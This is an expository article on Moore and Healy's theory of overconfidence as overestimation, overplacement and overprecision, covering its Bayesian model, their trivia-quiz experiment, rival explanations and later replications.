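# Moore and Healy's three varieties of overconfidence: overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

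## What are the three kinds of overconfidence, and how had research mixed them up?

Overconfidence is confidence greater than a person's performance or knowledge warrants. Psychologists and economists have blamed it for wars, strikes, failed businesses and stock market bubbles, and for decades many of them treated it as a single error. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), the psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy argued that the term covered three different errors: thinking you did better than you did, thinking you ranked higher among others than you did, and being too sure that you are right. They proposed a theory of how the errors relate and tested it in an experiment with trivia quizzes.

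### Three errors and their measures

Each error is a gap between a belief and a fact. Overestimation is the belief that your performance was better than it was:

overestimation = expected own score − actual own score

A negative result is underestimation. Moore and Healy apply the same idea beyond quiz scores, to people's estimates of their control over events, how long a job will take and their chances of success.

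Overplacement is the belief that you compare better with others than you do:

overplacement = (expected own score − expected other's score) − (actual own score − actual other's score)

The second bracket accounts for real differences in performance. A runner who correctly believes she beat her rival by three seconds is not overplacing herself. A negative result indicates underplacement.

Overprecision is being more certain of a belief than its accuracy warrants:

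overprecision = stated certainty − rate of being right

Researchers usually test for overprecision by asking questions with numerical answers, such as the length of the Nile, and having people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer. In the studies Moore and Healy review, these ranges contained the right answer less than half the time.

Suppose a student has finished a ten-question quiz and estimates her score before seeing her mark. She gives a 40% chance to a score of 6, 25% each to 5 and 7, and 5% each to 4 and 8. Her expected score, the average of these scores weighted by their probabilities, is 6, and she is 90% sure that she scored between 5 and 7. She expects the other students to have averaged 4. In fact, she scored 8 and the others also averaged 8.

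Her overestimation is 6 − 8 = −2, so she underestimated herself by two points. Her overplacement is (6 − 4) − (8 − 8) = 2, so she overplaced herself by two points. She was underconfident by one measure and overconfident by another on the same quiz. These results are consistent because the overplacement formula can be rearranged as the error about oneself minus the error about others, and she underrated herself by two points and everyone else by four.

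Her score also fell outside her 90% range, but one miss isn't enough to show overprecision. A 90% range should miss one time in ten, and she gave herself a 5% chance of scoring 8. Certainty can be compared with accuracy only over many judgments. Suppose she set 90% ranges for ten unrelated quizzes. Someone whose certainty was exactly right would still miss two or more about a quarter of the time, so two misses would mean little. That person would miss five or more only about once in 600 tries, so five misses would be strong evidence of overprecision. This is why researchers pool answers over many questions, many people or both.

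The word "overplacement" was itself new. Moore and Healy took it from Larrick, Burson and Soll (2007), in *Social comparison and confidence*. In a working-paper version of the same article, Burson, Larrick and Soll (2005) had defined it as the percentile a person claims minus the percentile she actually holds. They wanted to separate it from the better-than-average effect, in which most people in a group rate themselves above its average or median. Someone who claims the 80th percentile may well be there. The group as a whole cannot average 80, so a survey of claims alone can convict the group of an error without identifying a single person who made one. (Strictly, even a majority above the average is possible when a few very low scores drag the average down. A majority above the median is not.)

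Burson and colleagues were wary of the new measure because a person's actual score is used to calculate both overestimation and overplacement. The arithmetic alone will therefore tend to make the two rise and fall together, and this is also true of Moore and Healy's version. If the student had scored 6 instead of 8 and held the same beliefs, her overestimation and overplacement would both have been two points higher.

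### One word for three literatures

Moore and Healy searched PsycINFO, a database of psychology publications, for "overconfidence" to see how researchers had used the term. They got 365 results, 72% of which were empirical studies. About 64% of those studies examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement. The 5% figure understates the amount of research on how people rank themselves, because much of it used a different term. A search for "better-than-average" found 146 more articles.

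In these studies, researchers often assumed, openly or not, that the errors had a common cause. Moore and Healy list more than a dozen works with this assumption, including a 1999 paper on mutual fund investors whose first author was Moore. Some psychologists treated overestimation and overplacement as interchangeable signs of self-enhancement, the wish to think well of oneself. Popular writers went further. Burson and colleagues quote a book on behavioral economics by Belsky and Gilovich that illustrates overconfidence with a 1981 survey in which 90% of Swedish drivers called themselves above average. The survey is evidence about how people rank themselves, not about whether they misjudge their own scores or hold their beliefs too firmly.

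The number is also wrong. *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* (Koppel, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the survey, by the psychologist Ola Svenson, 69% of the Swedish participants put themselves above the median in skill and 77% in safety. The American participants were the ones who reached 93% in skill.

Moore and Healy argued that the three errors do not always appear together, and that researchers' habit of treating them as one had caused three separate problems.

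### Confidence in single answers

The most common way to study overestimation was the item-confidence method, which asks people how likely it is that they answered each question correctly. About 74% of the overestimation studies used it, or nearly half of all the empirical work in the count. Moore and Healy object that researchers cannot use it to distinguish overestimation from overprecision.

Their example comes from Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977), who asked general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Participants chose an answer and then stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was correct. Their confidence was systematically higher than their accuracy.

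Suppose someone answers ten such questions, states 90% confidence each time and gets seven right. Her result can be described as overestimation, because she expected nine correct answers and got seven, or as overprecision, because she was 90% certain of beliefs that were true 70% of the time. Both descriptions rest on the same difference between her confidence and her accuracy, so further analysis of her answers can't distinguish the two.

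To separate the two errors, a researcher needs a task on which a person could show one without the other. For instance, the task must let someone be too sure of having done badly, which combines overprecision with underestimation. The absinthe question doesn't allow this, because a participant who was certain that "precious stone" was wrong would have picked "liqueur" instead. The response scale goes no lower than 50% for the same reason, since anyone who thinks her choice is more likely wrong than right should switch.

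Asking people to estimate their score on a whole set of questions helps separate overestimation from overprecision. A person can be 95% sure that she got three or four out of ten when she got seven. She has underestimated her score, and if she is often wrong when she is that sure, she is also overprecise. Moore and Healy used this approach in their own experiment.

### Underconfidence

If overconfidence were one general failing, its opposite should be rare. It is in fact common for two of the three errors.

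People tend to underestimate their performance on easy tasks, on easy questions within a test, and when they are especially skilled. People with a lot of control over an outcome also tend to underestimate that control, while those with little overestimate theirs. People are more likely to overestimate how long a task will take when it is short. They also overestimate small risks, including the risk of dying in the coming year. Moore and Healy count overestimating a small risk as underestimation on an easy task, because the good outcome is likely. This classification is a little strained, but people are clearly too pessimistic in these cases.

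Underplacement is just as easy to find. In 1999, the psychologist Justin Kruger asked students to rank themselves against their classmates on eight abilities. On average they put themselves at about the 65th percentile for driving, but at the 28th for playing chess and between the 26th and 27th for juggling. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022) replicated the result in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty* with 756 American online workers, some of whom rated themselves on easier or harder versions of the same activities, such as juggling two balls or four. They rated themselves above average on the easier versions and below average on the harder ones. In a review of earlier findings, Moore and Small (2007), in *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment*, add that people think they are less likely than others to live past 100 and less able to cope with the death of a loved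 one.

Windschitl, Kruger and Simms (2003) had 50 students meet in pairs, chat for five minutes and then learn that they were about to compete in a trivia contest. Before playing, each student judged their chance of winning each of 30 possible categories. Tie-breakers ensured that every category would have exactly one winner, so the true average chance was 50% in each. Students who answered in percentages gave themselves, on average, about a 6% chance of winning on the indigenous vegetation of the Amazon and a 72% chance on driving rules. The average was 19% across the 15 hard categories and 63% across the 15 easy ones. Each of the 50 students was, on average, more optimistic about the easy categories than the hard ones.

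These students overlooked that a rival who had also grown up far from the Amazon would know as little about it as they did. Negotiators facing a deadline make the same mistake. The buyer and seller each believe that the time pressure will hurt them and help the other side.

Moore and Healy found that some ways of asking the question reduce overprecision, but they found none that reliably turns it into underprecision. However, they also object that the item-confidence method doesn't separate estimation from precision. If people state 80% confidence on two-option questions that they get right 90% of the time, they show underprecision as much as underestimation, and such results are common on easy questions. The claim that underprecision is rare therefore rests on studies that used ranges and similar measures.

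### Opposite errors on the same task

A single failing cannot explain the combined findings. Hard tasks produce the most overestimation and also the most underplacement, while easy tasks produce underestimation and overplacement. A person leaving a hard exam is likely to overestimate her score and also to think that most of the class beat her.

Burson and colleagues produced the reversal within one design to check whether it came from comparing studies with different participants and methods. They asked 40 students in Chicago for numerical estimates in five subject areas and 35 students in Michigan for estimates in five others. One task was to name the year in which a given author won the Nobel Prize in literature. To vary difficulty, they changed only how close an answer had to be. For the Nobel question, this was within five years of the truth in the hard version and within thirty in the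 easy one. Participants stated the probability that each answer was close enough and then guessed their percentile on each set of ten questions.

In all ten subject areas, the stricter standard widened the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers, but lowered the percentile that people claimed. Confidence fell, but accuracy fell further. Burson and colleagues cautioned that the two errors moved in opposite directions because of this difference. If another way of making a task harder lowered confidence more than accuracy, both errors would move in the same direction.

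Researchers kept treating overestimation and overplacement as one thing largely because of the tasks they chose. Those who studied overestimation favored hard trivia questions, on which people score badly and think they did better. Those who studied overplacement got their most impressive results from everyday skills like driving a car or getting along with others, where most people feel competent and assume that they stand out. Both groups were right to report overconfidence on their own measures.

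Neither kind of study was likely to reveal the conflict. Svenson asked drivers to rank themselves but did not test their driving, so his data could not show whether they also underestimated how well they drove. In a typical trivia study, researchers compared participants' confidence with their accuracy but did not ask how they thought others had done. If the two groups of researchers had swapped tasks, they would probably have reported widespread underconfidence. Moore and Healy cite evidence that even in driving, beginners, who still find it hard, think they are worse than average. Moore and Healy attributed the whole reversal to people knowing too little about their own performance and even less about other people's.

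## Why would people overestimate themselves on hard tasks yet rank themselves below others?

Suppose a student expects to score about 5 on a ten-question quiz, but the quiz is much harder than she expected. She feels she did badly, but she can't tell exactly how many answers she got wrong, and very low scores are unusual. She therefore guesses a score between the one she fears and the one she first expected, which will usually be higher than her actual score. She knows even less about how her classmates did. Her own trouble suggests that the quiz was hard for everyone, but perhaps the questions didn't suit her, so she lowers her estimate of their scores by less than she lowered her own. As a result, she overestimates her own score but still thinks the others did better.

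Moore and Healy's theory rests on regressive estimates, which lie between the score a person expects before seeing the task and the true score. People know their own performance imperfectly, so their estimates of themselves are regressive. They know other people's performance less well, so those estimates are more regressive still. On an unexpectedly easy quiz, people therefore underestimate themselves, underestimate others even more, and conclude that they did better than others.

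### The model

Moore and Healy split a person's score into two parts:

X = S + L

A quiz taker's score, X, is the sum of S and L. S is the average score of everyone who takes the quiz, which measures how easy the quiz is, and L is her own skill or luck relative to that average. Before the quiz, she expects S to be m and L to be 0, so she doesn't start out thinking she is better than anyone else. Her uncertainty about S has variance vS and her uncertainty about L has variance vL (variance measures how widely the possible values spread around their average). Another person's score is S plus that person's own L, so she expects others to score m too.

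Taking the quiz gives her a signal, an imperfect impression of how well she did:

Y = X + E

E is the error in her impression. It averages zero and has variance vE.

Bayes's theorem is the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. If all these quantities follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the revised estimate is a weighted average:

revised estimate = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × signal

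The weight w is the share of the signal's variance that comes from things irrelevant to the score she is estimating. For her own score, only the error is irrelevant:

w for herself = vE / (vS + vL + vE)

For someone else's score, her own skill or luck is irrelevant too, because the ease of the quiz is all that the two of them share:

w for others = (vL + vE) / (vS + vL + vE)

The second weight is larger, so her estimate of others stays closer to her prior expectation. If she then learns her actual score, the error drops out:

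w for others, once she knows her own score = vL / (vS + vL)

Grieco and Hogarth (2008), in *Overconfidence in absolute and relative performance*, give an equivalent formula for a student whose teacher grades on a curve. Even without knowing anyone else's score, she can learn something about her rank from her own if she had some idea of the class average beforehand. She should move that estimate only part of the way toward her own score, so if she did better than she expected, she should conclude that she is probably above average.

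The weight given here for a person's own score differs from the one in the 2008 article. In the formula for that score, Moore and Healy print (vL + vE) / (vS + vL + vE), which is the weight for other people's scores. This looks like a misprint. They remark on the next page that someone whose signal had no error would estimate her score correctly, but with vE at zero the printed weight would still pull her estimate toward her prior expectation. *Bayesian Overconfidence*, a shorter account of the same model, gives no explicit weights, so it doesn't settle which weight was intended. The direction of the predictions is the same either way, because both weights put her estimate of her own score between her expectation and her signal, and the article's formula for other people's scores is correct.

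### A worked example

Let m = 5, vS = 4, vL = 2 and vE = 2. The weight on the prior expectation is then 2/8 for the student herself and 4/8 for others. If her signal is 9, she expects 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 9 = 8 for herself and 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 9 = 7 for others. If her signal is 1, she expects 2 for herself and 3 for others.

Given what she knows, 8 is her best estimate. She thinks high scores are rarer than middling ones, so a signal of 9 is more likely to be too high than too low. A researcher who has marked the quiz can group students by their actual scores. Among those who scored 9, the signals average 9, so the estimates average 8, a point too low.

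Now suppose the quiz is so easy that the whole class averages 9. The average student expects 8 for herself and 7 for others. On average, the class underestimates itself by one point and overplaces itself by one point. If the class averages 1, it overestimates and underplaces itself by one point. These are the theory's four predictions. In general, if the class average is d points above what people expected:

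average overestimation = −d × vE / (vS + vL + vE)

average overplacement = d × vL / (vS + vL + vE)

Moore and Healy derive overplacement by showing that a person with a high score will expect to have beaten others, but she may be right. If she scores 9 on a quiz where the class averages 5, she thinks she beat the average by one point when she beat it by four, and their corrected measure counts this as underplacement. Across a whole class, the real differences cancel out, so the prediction of overplacement holds on average.

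### What counts as easy

"Easy" in this theory means easier than expected. If everyone scores 7, the quiz was easy for people who expected 5 and hard for people who expected 9, and the two groups should make opposite errors. A fair test therefore has to measure what people expected beforehand. Moore and Small acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain where those expectations come from.

In the two formulas, misestimation comes from E, the error in people's impressions of themselves, while misplacement comes from L, because people can't tell how much of their result is due to them and how much to the task. Learning their exact scores therefore corrects people's misestimation but not their misplacement. If the student with a signal of 9 learns that she did score 9, she no longer underestimates herself. But she now expects others to score 7.67, so the gap she sees between her score and theirs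 grows from 1 point to 1.33.

This may be why experience doesn't stop drivers from thinking they are better than average. Someone with twenty years of safe driving knows her own record well, but she would also need to know other people's records to tell whether she is skilled or whether driving safely is easy.

Moore and Small tested this by controlling what people learned. They asked 251 students to guess the weights of people in ten photographs. A guess counted as correct if it was within 30 pounds in the easy version or within 4 pounds in the hard one. People have little sense of how well they are doing on this task, so the researchers could supply that information. They told some students their own score, others the average score of earlier participants, and the rest nothing.

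Students who learned neither their own score nor the average placed themselves about 1.0 point ahead of others on the easy version and 0.2 behind on the hard one. Those who learned their own score placed themselves 1.2 ahead and 0.7 behind, so knowing more about their own performance increased the difference between versions, as the theory predicts. Those who learned the average score placed themselves about half a point ahead on both versions.

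The last result only partly supports the theory. According to the theory, students who know more about others than about themselves should place themselves below others on the easy version, but these students didn't. Moore and Small suggest that the wish to think well of oneself explains this, since it can affect judgments most when people know how others did but not how they did themselves.

### Vague beliefs

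Moore and Healy also predict that people with broad subjective probability distributions (the probabilities they assign to each possible score) should make larger errors of estimation, because someone with only a vague idea of her score should rely more on her prior expectation. If vE rises from 2 to 6 in the example, the student who receives a signal of 9 expects a score of 7 instead of 8 and is less sure of it.

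Moore and Healy also predict that people with vaguer beliefs about others will misplace themselves more. In the model, this depends on why the beliefs are vague. If people differ more from one another (a larger vL), a person's own result is a weaker guide to others' results, and misplacement grows. If she has a poorer signal of her own result (a larger vE), her beliefs about others also become vaguer, but her estimate of herself moves closer to her prior expectation. With vE at 6, she expects 6.33 for others, and the gap between her two estimates shrinks from 1 point to 0.67.

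### How rational people need to be

Moore and Healy don't believe that people are perfect Bayesians. They chose Bayes's theorem because it let them state the theory clearly, and they argue that their predictions require only that people's revised beliefs fall somewhere between their expectations and the new evidence. (Whether the resulting errors are irrational at all is a separate dispute, in which the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra have argued that a majority can rationally believe itself better than average.)

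The weak requirement is enough for estimation. It is also enough for placement once people know their own scores, because those with a high score will estimate that others scored lower and so believe they are above average. Before people know their scores, the theory needs the extra assumption that they revise their beliefs about themselves more than their beliefs about others. Otherwise, a student with a signal of 9 could revise her own expected score from 5 to 6 and everyone else's from 5 to 8. Both estimates would have moved in the right direction, but she would underplace herself on an easy quiz. The extra assumption is plausible when people have better information about themselves than about others.

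### Smokers and cancer

Moore and Healy apply the theory to a debate about whether smokers understand their risks. The economist Kip Viscusi found that smokers overestimate their chance of getting lung cancer, which makes them look too pessimistic. But the psychologists Neil Weinstein and Paul Slovic found that smokers think they are at less risk than other smokers, which makes them look too optimistic.

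Smokers can overestimate their own risk and still rate it below other smokers' if they start with an exaggerated idea of the danger and know more about their own habits and health than about those of other smokers. Suppose, for illustration, that they initially expect a 40% risk and the true figure is 15%. With the weights from the quiz example, the average smoker would overestimate both risks, putting her own at about 21% and other smokers' at about 28%.

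Moore and Healy point to the same combination in judgments of risk. Women greatly overestimate their chance of getting breast cancer but think other women are at more risk, and Americans have judged their risk of injury in a terrorist attack the same way.

Here Moore and Healy are fitting their theory to existing results, and they don't show what the smokers believed before they had any information about themselves. The wish to feel safe would also explain why smokers think others are in more danger, but not why they exaggerate their own risk. It also fits badly with people's pessimism about rare good outcomes, such as living past 100.

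A better test removes people's advantage in knowing about themselves. When chance alone decides the result, people know no more about their own future performance than about anyone else's, so the theory predicts that they won't rank themselves above or below others. Moore and Healy cite an experiment by Moore and Daylian Cain in which people thought they were better than others on easy tasks, worse on hard ones and equal when chance decided.

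### Rival explanations

Before 2008, psychologists had several explanations for the hard–easy effect, in which people overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones.

One explanation is random error. Someone who got one question right out of ten can guess nine points too high but only one point too low, so random errors push the average guess up. In 1994, Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu developed an explanation based on such error. Moore and Healy regard it as compatible with theirs but incomplete, because researchers had not applied it to placement. It can be extended to placement because, as Grieco and Hogarth describe it, judgments of others contain more error than judgments of oneself and so follow the truth less closely.

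A simulation by Krueger and Heck, in *The End of Overconfidence*, shows that the pattern needs few psychological assumptions. They generated 5,000 artificial cases in which true scores had a correlation of 0.55 with estimates of oneself but only 0.2 with estimates of others. Overestimation and overplacement (here the estimate of oneself minus the estimate of others) had a correlation of +0.25 across individual cases, but −0.98 when Krueger and Heck averaged the estimates at each level of true score. The simulation involved no Bayesian reasoning, so finding the reversal in real data is weak evidence that people reason that way.

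The Bayesian model goes further than this by specifying that estimates regress toward the prior expectation, which researchers can measure. It also covers judgments with no natural floor or ceiling, such as how much profit a firm will make.

A second explanation is that researchers tend to choose questions with surprising answers. Most people would say that New York is farther north than Rome, because colder cities usually are, but Rome is farther north. A quiz full of such questions makes people look overconfident when they are relying on rules that usually work. Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting argued in 1991 that researchers should instead draw questions at random from a familiar class, and overconfidence falls when they do. Moore and Healy accept this finding and offer two reasons for it. Random draws include some very easy questions, on which people tend to underestimate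 themselves, and people can judge their own answers better in familiar subjects. In their view, the tricky questions produced overestimation because they were harder than participants expected.

The main rival explanation for how people rank themselves against others is that they give too much weight to what they know about themselves and neglect everyone else's ability. This would explain why the students expected to lose a contest on Amazonian plants. Much of the support comes from studies in which people's comparisons correlate closely with their ratings of themselves and hardly at all with their ratings of others.

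Moore and Small object that perfectly accurate people would produce the same result. Suppose everyone in a class knows their own height and the class average. If each person is asked how much taller than average they are, the answers will vary only with their own height, because they all use the same average. A researcher could mistake this pattern for self-centeredness.

In a trivia experiment, Moore and Healy calculated that participants should have given their estimate of others about 80% as much weight as their estimate of themselves. Participants gave it 74% as much weight when they said how many points ahead or behind they were, but only 39% when they rated themselves on a seven-point scale from "well below average" to "well above average". So people do give too much weight to their estimates of themselves, but this matters most when the question is vague. Moore and Healy also concede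 that overplacement and underplacement both tend to be stronger when researchers ask for a direct comparison than when they subtract people's estimates of others from their estimates of themselves, and that their theory doesn't explain this.

Overweighting can't explain why the separate estimates differ. The effect also occurs when people aren't judging themselves. Moore and Small had 113 volunteers compare two strangers who had taken the same quiz, after seeing the completed answers of only one. The pattern was the same as in their other experiments, with the better-known stranger in place of the self.

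Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017), in *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, raise a different objection: the Bayesian model describes how people learn from a task, so it can't predict errors they make before finishing it. In their experiment, 410 people tried to solve anagrams at up to three levels of difficulty. Before starting, they watched a one-minute demonstration and stated their chance of succeeding at each level. They were underconfident about the easy level and overconfident about the harder ones.

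Lévy-Garboua and colleagues attribute this to doubt. Someone who thinks she will probably succeed imagines failing and treats the thought as evidence, while someone who expects to fail imagines succeeding and does the same. Their objection to Moore and Healy's theory is fair as the theory is stated, because Moore and Healy apply it to beliefs after a task. But the demonstration was a signal too, though a poor one, and a Bayesian who had seen it would also make regressive estimates. The doubt theory would have a clearer advantage if the errors appeared in people who had learned nothing about the task.

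### What the theory leaves out

Moore and Healy say that their theory does not cover motivation. People lower their predictions of their own performance as a test approaches, and they predict better results for hypothetical tasks than for real ones. Neither pattern follows from what people know about themselves and others. The model could include some wishful thinking by assuming that people start out expecting to score above average (an L above zero), which would raise their estimates of themselves on easy and hard tasks alike, but it would not explain why they expect this. The theory also does not explain why some people are more overconfident than others, although earlier studies had linked overconfidence to narcissism, gender and cognitive ability.

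The theory also offers no cause for overprecision, which Moore later tried to explain separately, and the model can show only what effects overprecision would have. In *Bayesian Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy write that people who overrate the quality of their signals should make smaller errors of both estimation and placement. Their model supports the claim about estimation but not the one about placement. If the student in the example wrongly believes that her signal is perfect, she concludes from a signal of 9 that she scored 9, and she expects others to score 7.67. Students like her would estimate their own scores correctly on average, but they would overplace themselves more than students who knew how unreliable their impressions were.

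## Do experiments bear the theory out, and are the errors irrational?

Moore and Healy tested their theory on 82 people at Carnegie Mellon University, recruited through an advertisement for "Tons o' Trivia". Each participant took 18 ten-question quizzes, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics, such as science, sports and music. The order was random, except that every block of three quizzes contained one of each difficulty.

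In every round, participants forecast their own score and the score of a randomly selected earlier participant by assigning a probability to each score from 0 to 10. They made both forecasts before seeing the quiz and again after taking it. Then they marked their own answers and forecast the other person's score a third time. At the end of the round, they learned the other person's score and their own percentile rank.

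Participants could earn up to $25 for their rank and up to $2 for each forecast. On average, they earned the most from the forecasts by reporting their honest probabilities. A forecast earned $2 if it gave the right score a 100% chance and nothing if it gave a wrong score a 100% chance.

Before the quizzes, participants expected an average of 5.36 for themselves and 5.36 for the other person, so they didn't start out thinking they were better. Their estimates after taking each quiz, but before marking it, gave these averages:

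| Quiz | Actual score | Estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

All four of the theory's predictions held. The results also support an extra assumption the theory depends on, that people revise their beliefs about themselves more than their beliefs about others. Taking a quiz moved participants' estimates of their own scores by 3.43 points on average and their estimates of the other person's score by 2.63.

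### Two correlations with opposite signs

Across the 18 quizzes, average overestimation and average overplacement correlated at −.64. Among the people taking any one quiz, the correlation was positive, averaging .29.

Suppose two students, Ann and Beth, take a hard quiz on which everyone scores 1, and both think others scored 3. Ann thinks she scored 1, so her overestimation is 0 and her overplacement is −2. Beth thinks she scored 3, so her overestimation is 2 and her overplacement is 0. Beth is higher on both measures because both include her belief about her own score. They then take an easy quiz on which everyone scores 9, and both think others scored 7. Ann thinks she scored 9, so her overestimation is 0 and her overplacement is 2. Beth thinks she scored 7, so her overestimation is −2 and her overplacement is 0. On each quiz, the student with the higher overestimation also has the higher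 overplacement. But from the hard quiz to the easy one, the pair's average overestimation falls from 1 to −1 while their average overplacement rises from −1 to 1.

The negative correlation is therefore about tasks, and it doesn't imply that people who overestimate themselves tend to underplace themselves.

### No learning over 18 rounds

Participants did not get steadily better at estimating their scores. On hard quizzes, average overestimation fell from 1.15 in the first block to 0.69 in the second, but then stayed between 0.63 and 0.87. Underplacement on hard quizzes was 1.46 points in the first block and 1.39 in the last.

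Moore and Healy had expected this, because errors produced by sensible reasoning leave little room for improvement. That explains the forecasts made before each quiz well, since participants could not tell how hard the next one would be, but it explains the estimates they made afterward less well. By the last block, they had taken five hard quizzes and learned another person's score each time. A good Bayesian would have noticed that when she could answer almost nothing, other people usually couldn't either. Yet the averages imply that participants thought the other person had scored nearly 3 on hard quizzes, when the average was 0.71. The persistence of this error fits Moore and Healy's weaker claim, that people revise their beliefs in the right direction, better than it fits the full Bayesian model.

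### Overprecision and precision

To measure overprecision, Moore and Healy took from each forecast the range of scores whose total probability came closest to 90%. Participants gave these ranges an average probability of 90.5%, but the true score fell within them only 73.1% of the time.

Most of the gap came from the forecasts made before the quiz, when the ranges contained the true score 55.1% of the time. Two-thirds of the quizzes had an average score near 9 or below 1, so anyone who gave a narrow range around a middling score was bound to miss often. After the quiz, the figure rose to 85.6%, which means participants were still slightly too sure of themselves.

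Participants who gave wider ranges tended to make larger errors. On easy quizzes, those who gave wider ranges for their own scores underestimated themselves more (a correlation of .45), and on hard quizzes they overestimated themselves more (.47). Those who gave wider ranges for the other person's score overplaced themselves more on easy quizzes (.38) and underplaced themselves more on hard ones (.27).

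In the abstract of their 2008 article, Moore and Healy write of overprecision that "its presence reduces the magnitude of both overestimation and overplacement". But the article's correlations concern precision, which is the narrowness of a range, and a narrow range is overprecise only if it misses too often. A participant who knows that she scored 9 will give a narrow range and make no error, without being overprecise. Good information alone would produce both the narrow ranges and the small errors. To support the claim in the abstract, Moore and Healy would have needed to show that people whose certainty exceeded their accuracy made smaller errors than equally well-informed people whose certainty did not. The article's conclusion is more careful and says only that more precise beliefs tend to go with smaller errors.

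Arithmetic also explains part of the correlation on the hard quizzes. If someone scored 0, any probability she gives to other scores both widens her range and raises her expected score above her actual score.

### Floors, ceilings and the point where estimates cross

The same arithmetic is a problem for the main result. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu had proposed random error as the cause of the hard–easy effect. Average scores on the hard and easy quizzes were so close to the ends of the scale that random error could have produced the errors of estimation even if prior expectations had no influence. If random errors were larger in guesses about others than in guesses about oneself, they could have produced the errors of placement too.

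Moore and Healy have some evidence that expectations mattered. Among participants with the same score on equally hard quizzes, those who had expected the other person to score one point higher estimated that person's score 0.28 points higher afterward. For their own scores, the figure was only 0.08. The theory predicts this difference, and limits at the ends of the scale don't explain it. But some people may give generous estimates of others whenever they are asked, which would produce the same link. A stronger test would change what people expect while keeping actual scores near the middle of the scale.

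The estimates also crossed the true scores at a higher point than the theory predicts. People should overestimate scores below their prior expectation and underestimate scores above it, so the crossing should have been at 5.36. When Moore and Healy drew straight lines through the average estimates, the lines for people's own scores and for others' scores both crossed the true scores at about 7.

Moore and Healy suggest that people had better information on easy quizzes. Someone who names the capital of the United States knows she is right, but someone who guesses the best-selling album of all time may have no idea. This would make errors smaller on easy quizzes than on hard ones, as they were. A straight line fitted to such uneven errors will cross above the prior expectation even if the theory is correct. The explanation is reasonable, but they came up with it after seeing the data. They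 call their results "illustrative, not definitive".

### Later tests

In the 2022 replication of Kruger's rankings, online workers called themselves better than average at easy activities and worse at hard ones, which confirms that difficulty changes how people rank themselves. But the researchers collected only ratings and did not test how well anyone could drive or juggle, so they could not subtract real differences in skill from those ratings. The study therefore can't show how much of the better- and worse-than-average effects was overplacement or underplacement.

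In another replication with actual scores, in 2005, Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini had groups vote on how to hand out a bonus. Either the top half of the group on a vocabulary test would get it, or each person would roll a die for a 50% chance of getting it. People who thought they were better than the median should have voted for the test. When the test was hard and the money was real, only 39% voted for it, which Hoelzl and Rustichini took as a sign of underplacement.

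Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, suspected that the lottery had attracted votes for another reason. Everyone in the group could win with dice, but the test could pay only half of them. Protte ran the vote online with German speakers, using 20 word-analogy questions and real bonuses. One group chose between the test and a lottery like the original, and the other between the test and a lottery with exactly 50 winners among 100 people. The test got 74.4% of the votes in the first group and 71.7% in the second, so the type of lottery made no detectable difference.

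This fails to reproduce the 39%, but it is little evidence about underplacement on hard tasks, because the new test wasn't very hard. Participants got about 13 of the 20 questions right, compared with about 7 on the original hard test and 16 on the easy one. They had also done well on three sample questions just before voting. The share who voted for the test was 10% among those who got none of the samples right, and 44%, 71% and 83% among those who got one, two and three right. People who did better on the samples predicted higher scores for both themselves and the group, but the link was weaker for the group. Moore and Healy's theory would predict this, though participants had unlimited time on the samples and could have looked up the answers.

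The votes were also only a rough measure of belief, because 41% of the participants who expected to score no better than the group average still voted for the test. Some said that rewarding merit was fair, or that they would rather depend on themselves than on luck.

### How most people can rationally think they are better

Even a perfect measure of people's beliefs would not show whether they had reasoned badly. In 2011, Benoît and Dubra argued that most evidence for the better-than-average effect is consistent with perfect reasoning.

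Suppose half of all drivers are good and never crash, and the other half are bad and have a 40% chance of crashing each year. New drivers know these figures but not which kind they are. After a year, 20% of all drivers have crashed, and they know they are bad. The other 80% are all the good drivers (50% of the total) and the bad drivers who did not crash (30%). Each driver without a crash should therefore put the chance of being good at 50/80, or 62.5%.

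If a researcher asks these drivers whether they are probably in the better half, 80% will correctly say yes, because each of them has a 62.5% chance of being there. The group as a whole is not overconfident either, since the average probability that drivers give to being in the better half is 0.8 × 62.5% + 0.2 × 0% = 50%.

So a researcher who only counts the people who call themselves better than the median cannot show that anyone has made a mistake. The researcher also needs to know how sure they are, or how high they place themselves. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2009), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, turned this into a test. Suppose seven people out of ten each believe they have at least a 50% chance of being in the top three. If they were all right, the top three would contain at least 3.5 people on average, which is impossible. At most six of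 the ten can rationally believe this. In general, if a share x of a group believe they have at least a probability q of being in the top share y, their beliefs can be rational only if q × x is no greater than y.

Some older results fail this test. In Svenson's survey, 82.5% of the American drivers put themselves in the top 30% for skill. If they meant that they had at least a 50% chance of being in that group, no more than 60% could rationally have put themselves there. Protte notes that the Swedish drivers' answers pass the test.

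### Bets on an easy quiz

In their own experiment, Benoît and colleagues showed 129 people sample questions from an easy quiz of logic and math puzzles. Before taking the quiz, participants made three choices between betting $10 on their score and betting it on a draw from a bag of poker chips. In the first choice, 74% preferred betting that they would score in the top half to a draw with a 50% chance of winning, which is possible in a rational group. When the draw had a 60% chance of winning, 64% bet on being in the top half, below the 83% maximum for a rational group. When they had to score in the top 30% to win, 52% preferred that bet to a 50% draw, below the maximum of 60%. The researchers could not reject the hypothesis that everyone was rational.

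Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) later reached a different conclusion from the same data. In this longer paper with the same title, published in a journal in 2015, they checked the bets against the scores. At least half of the people who bet on reaching the top 30% should have done so. Only 33% did, barely more than if they had bet at random. A rational group would do this badly less than 1% of the time.

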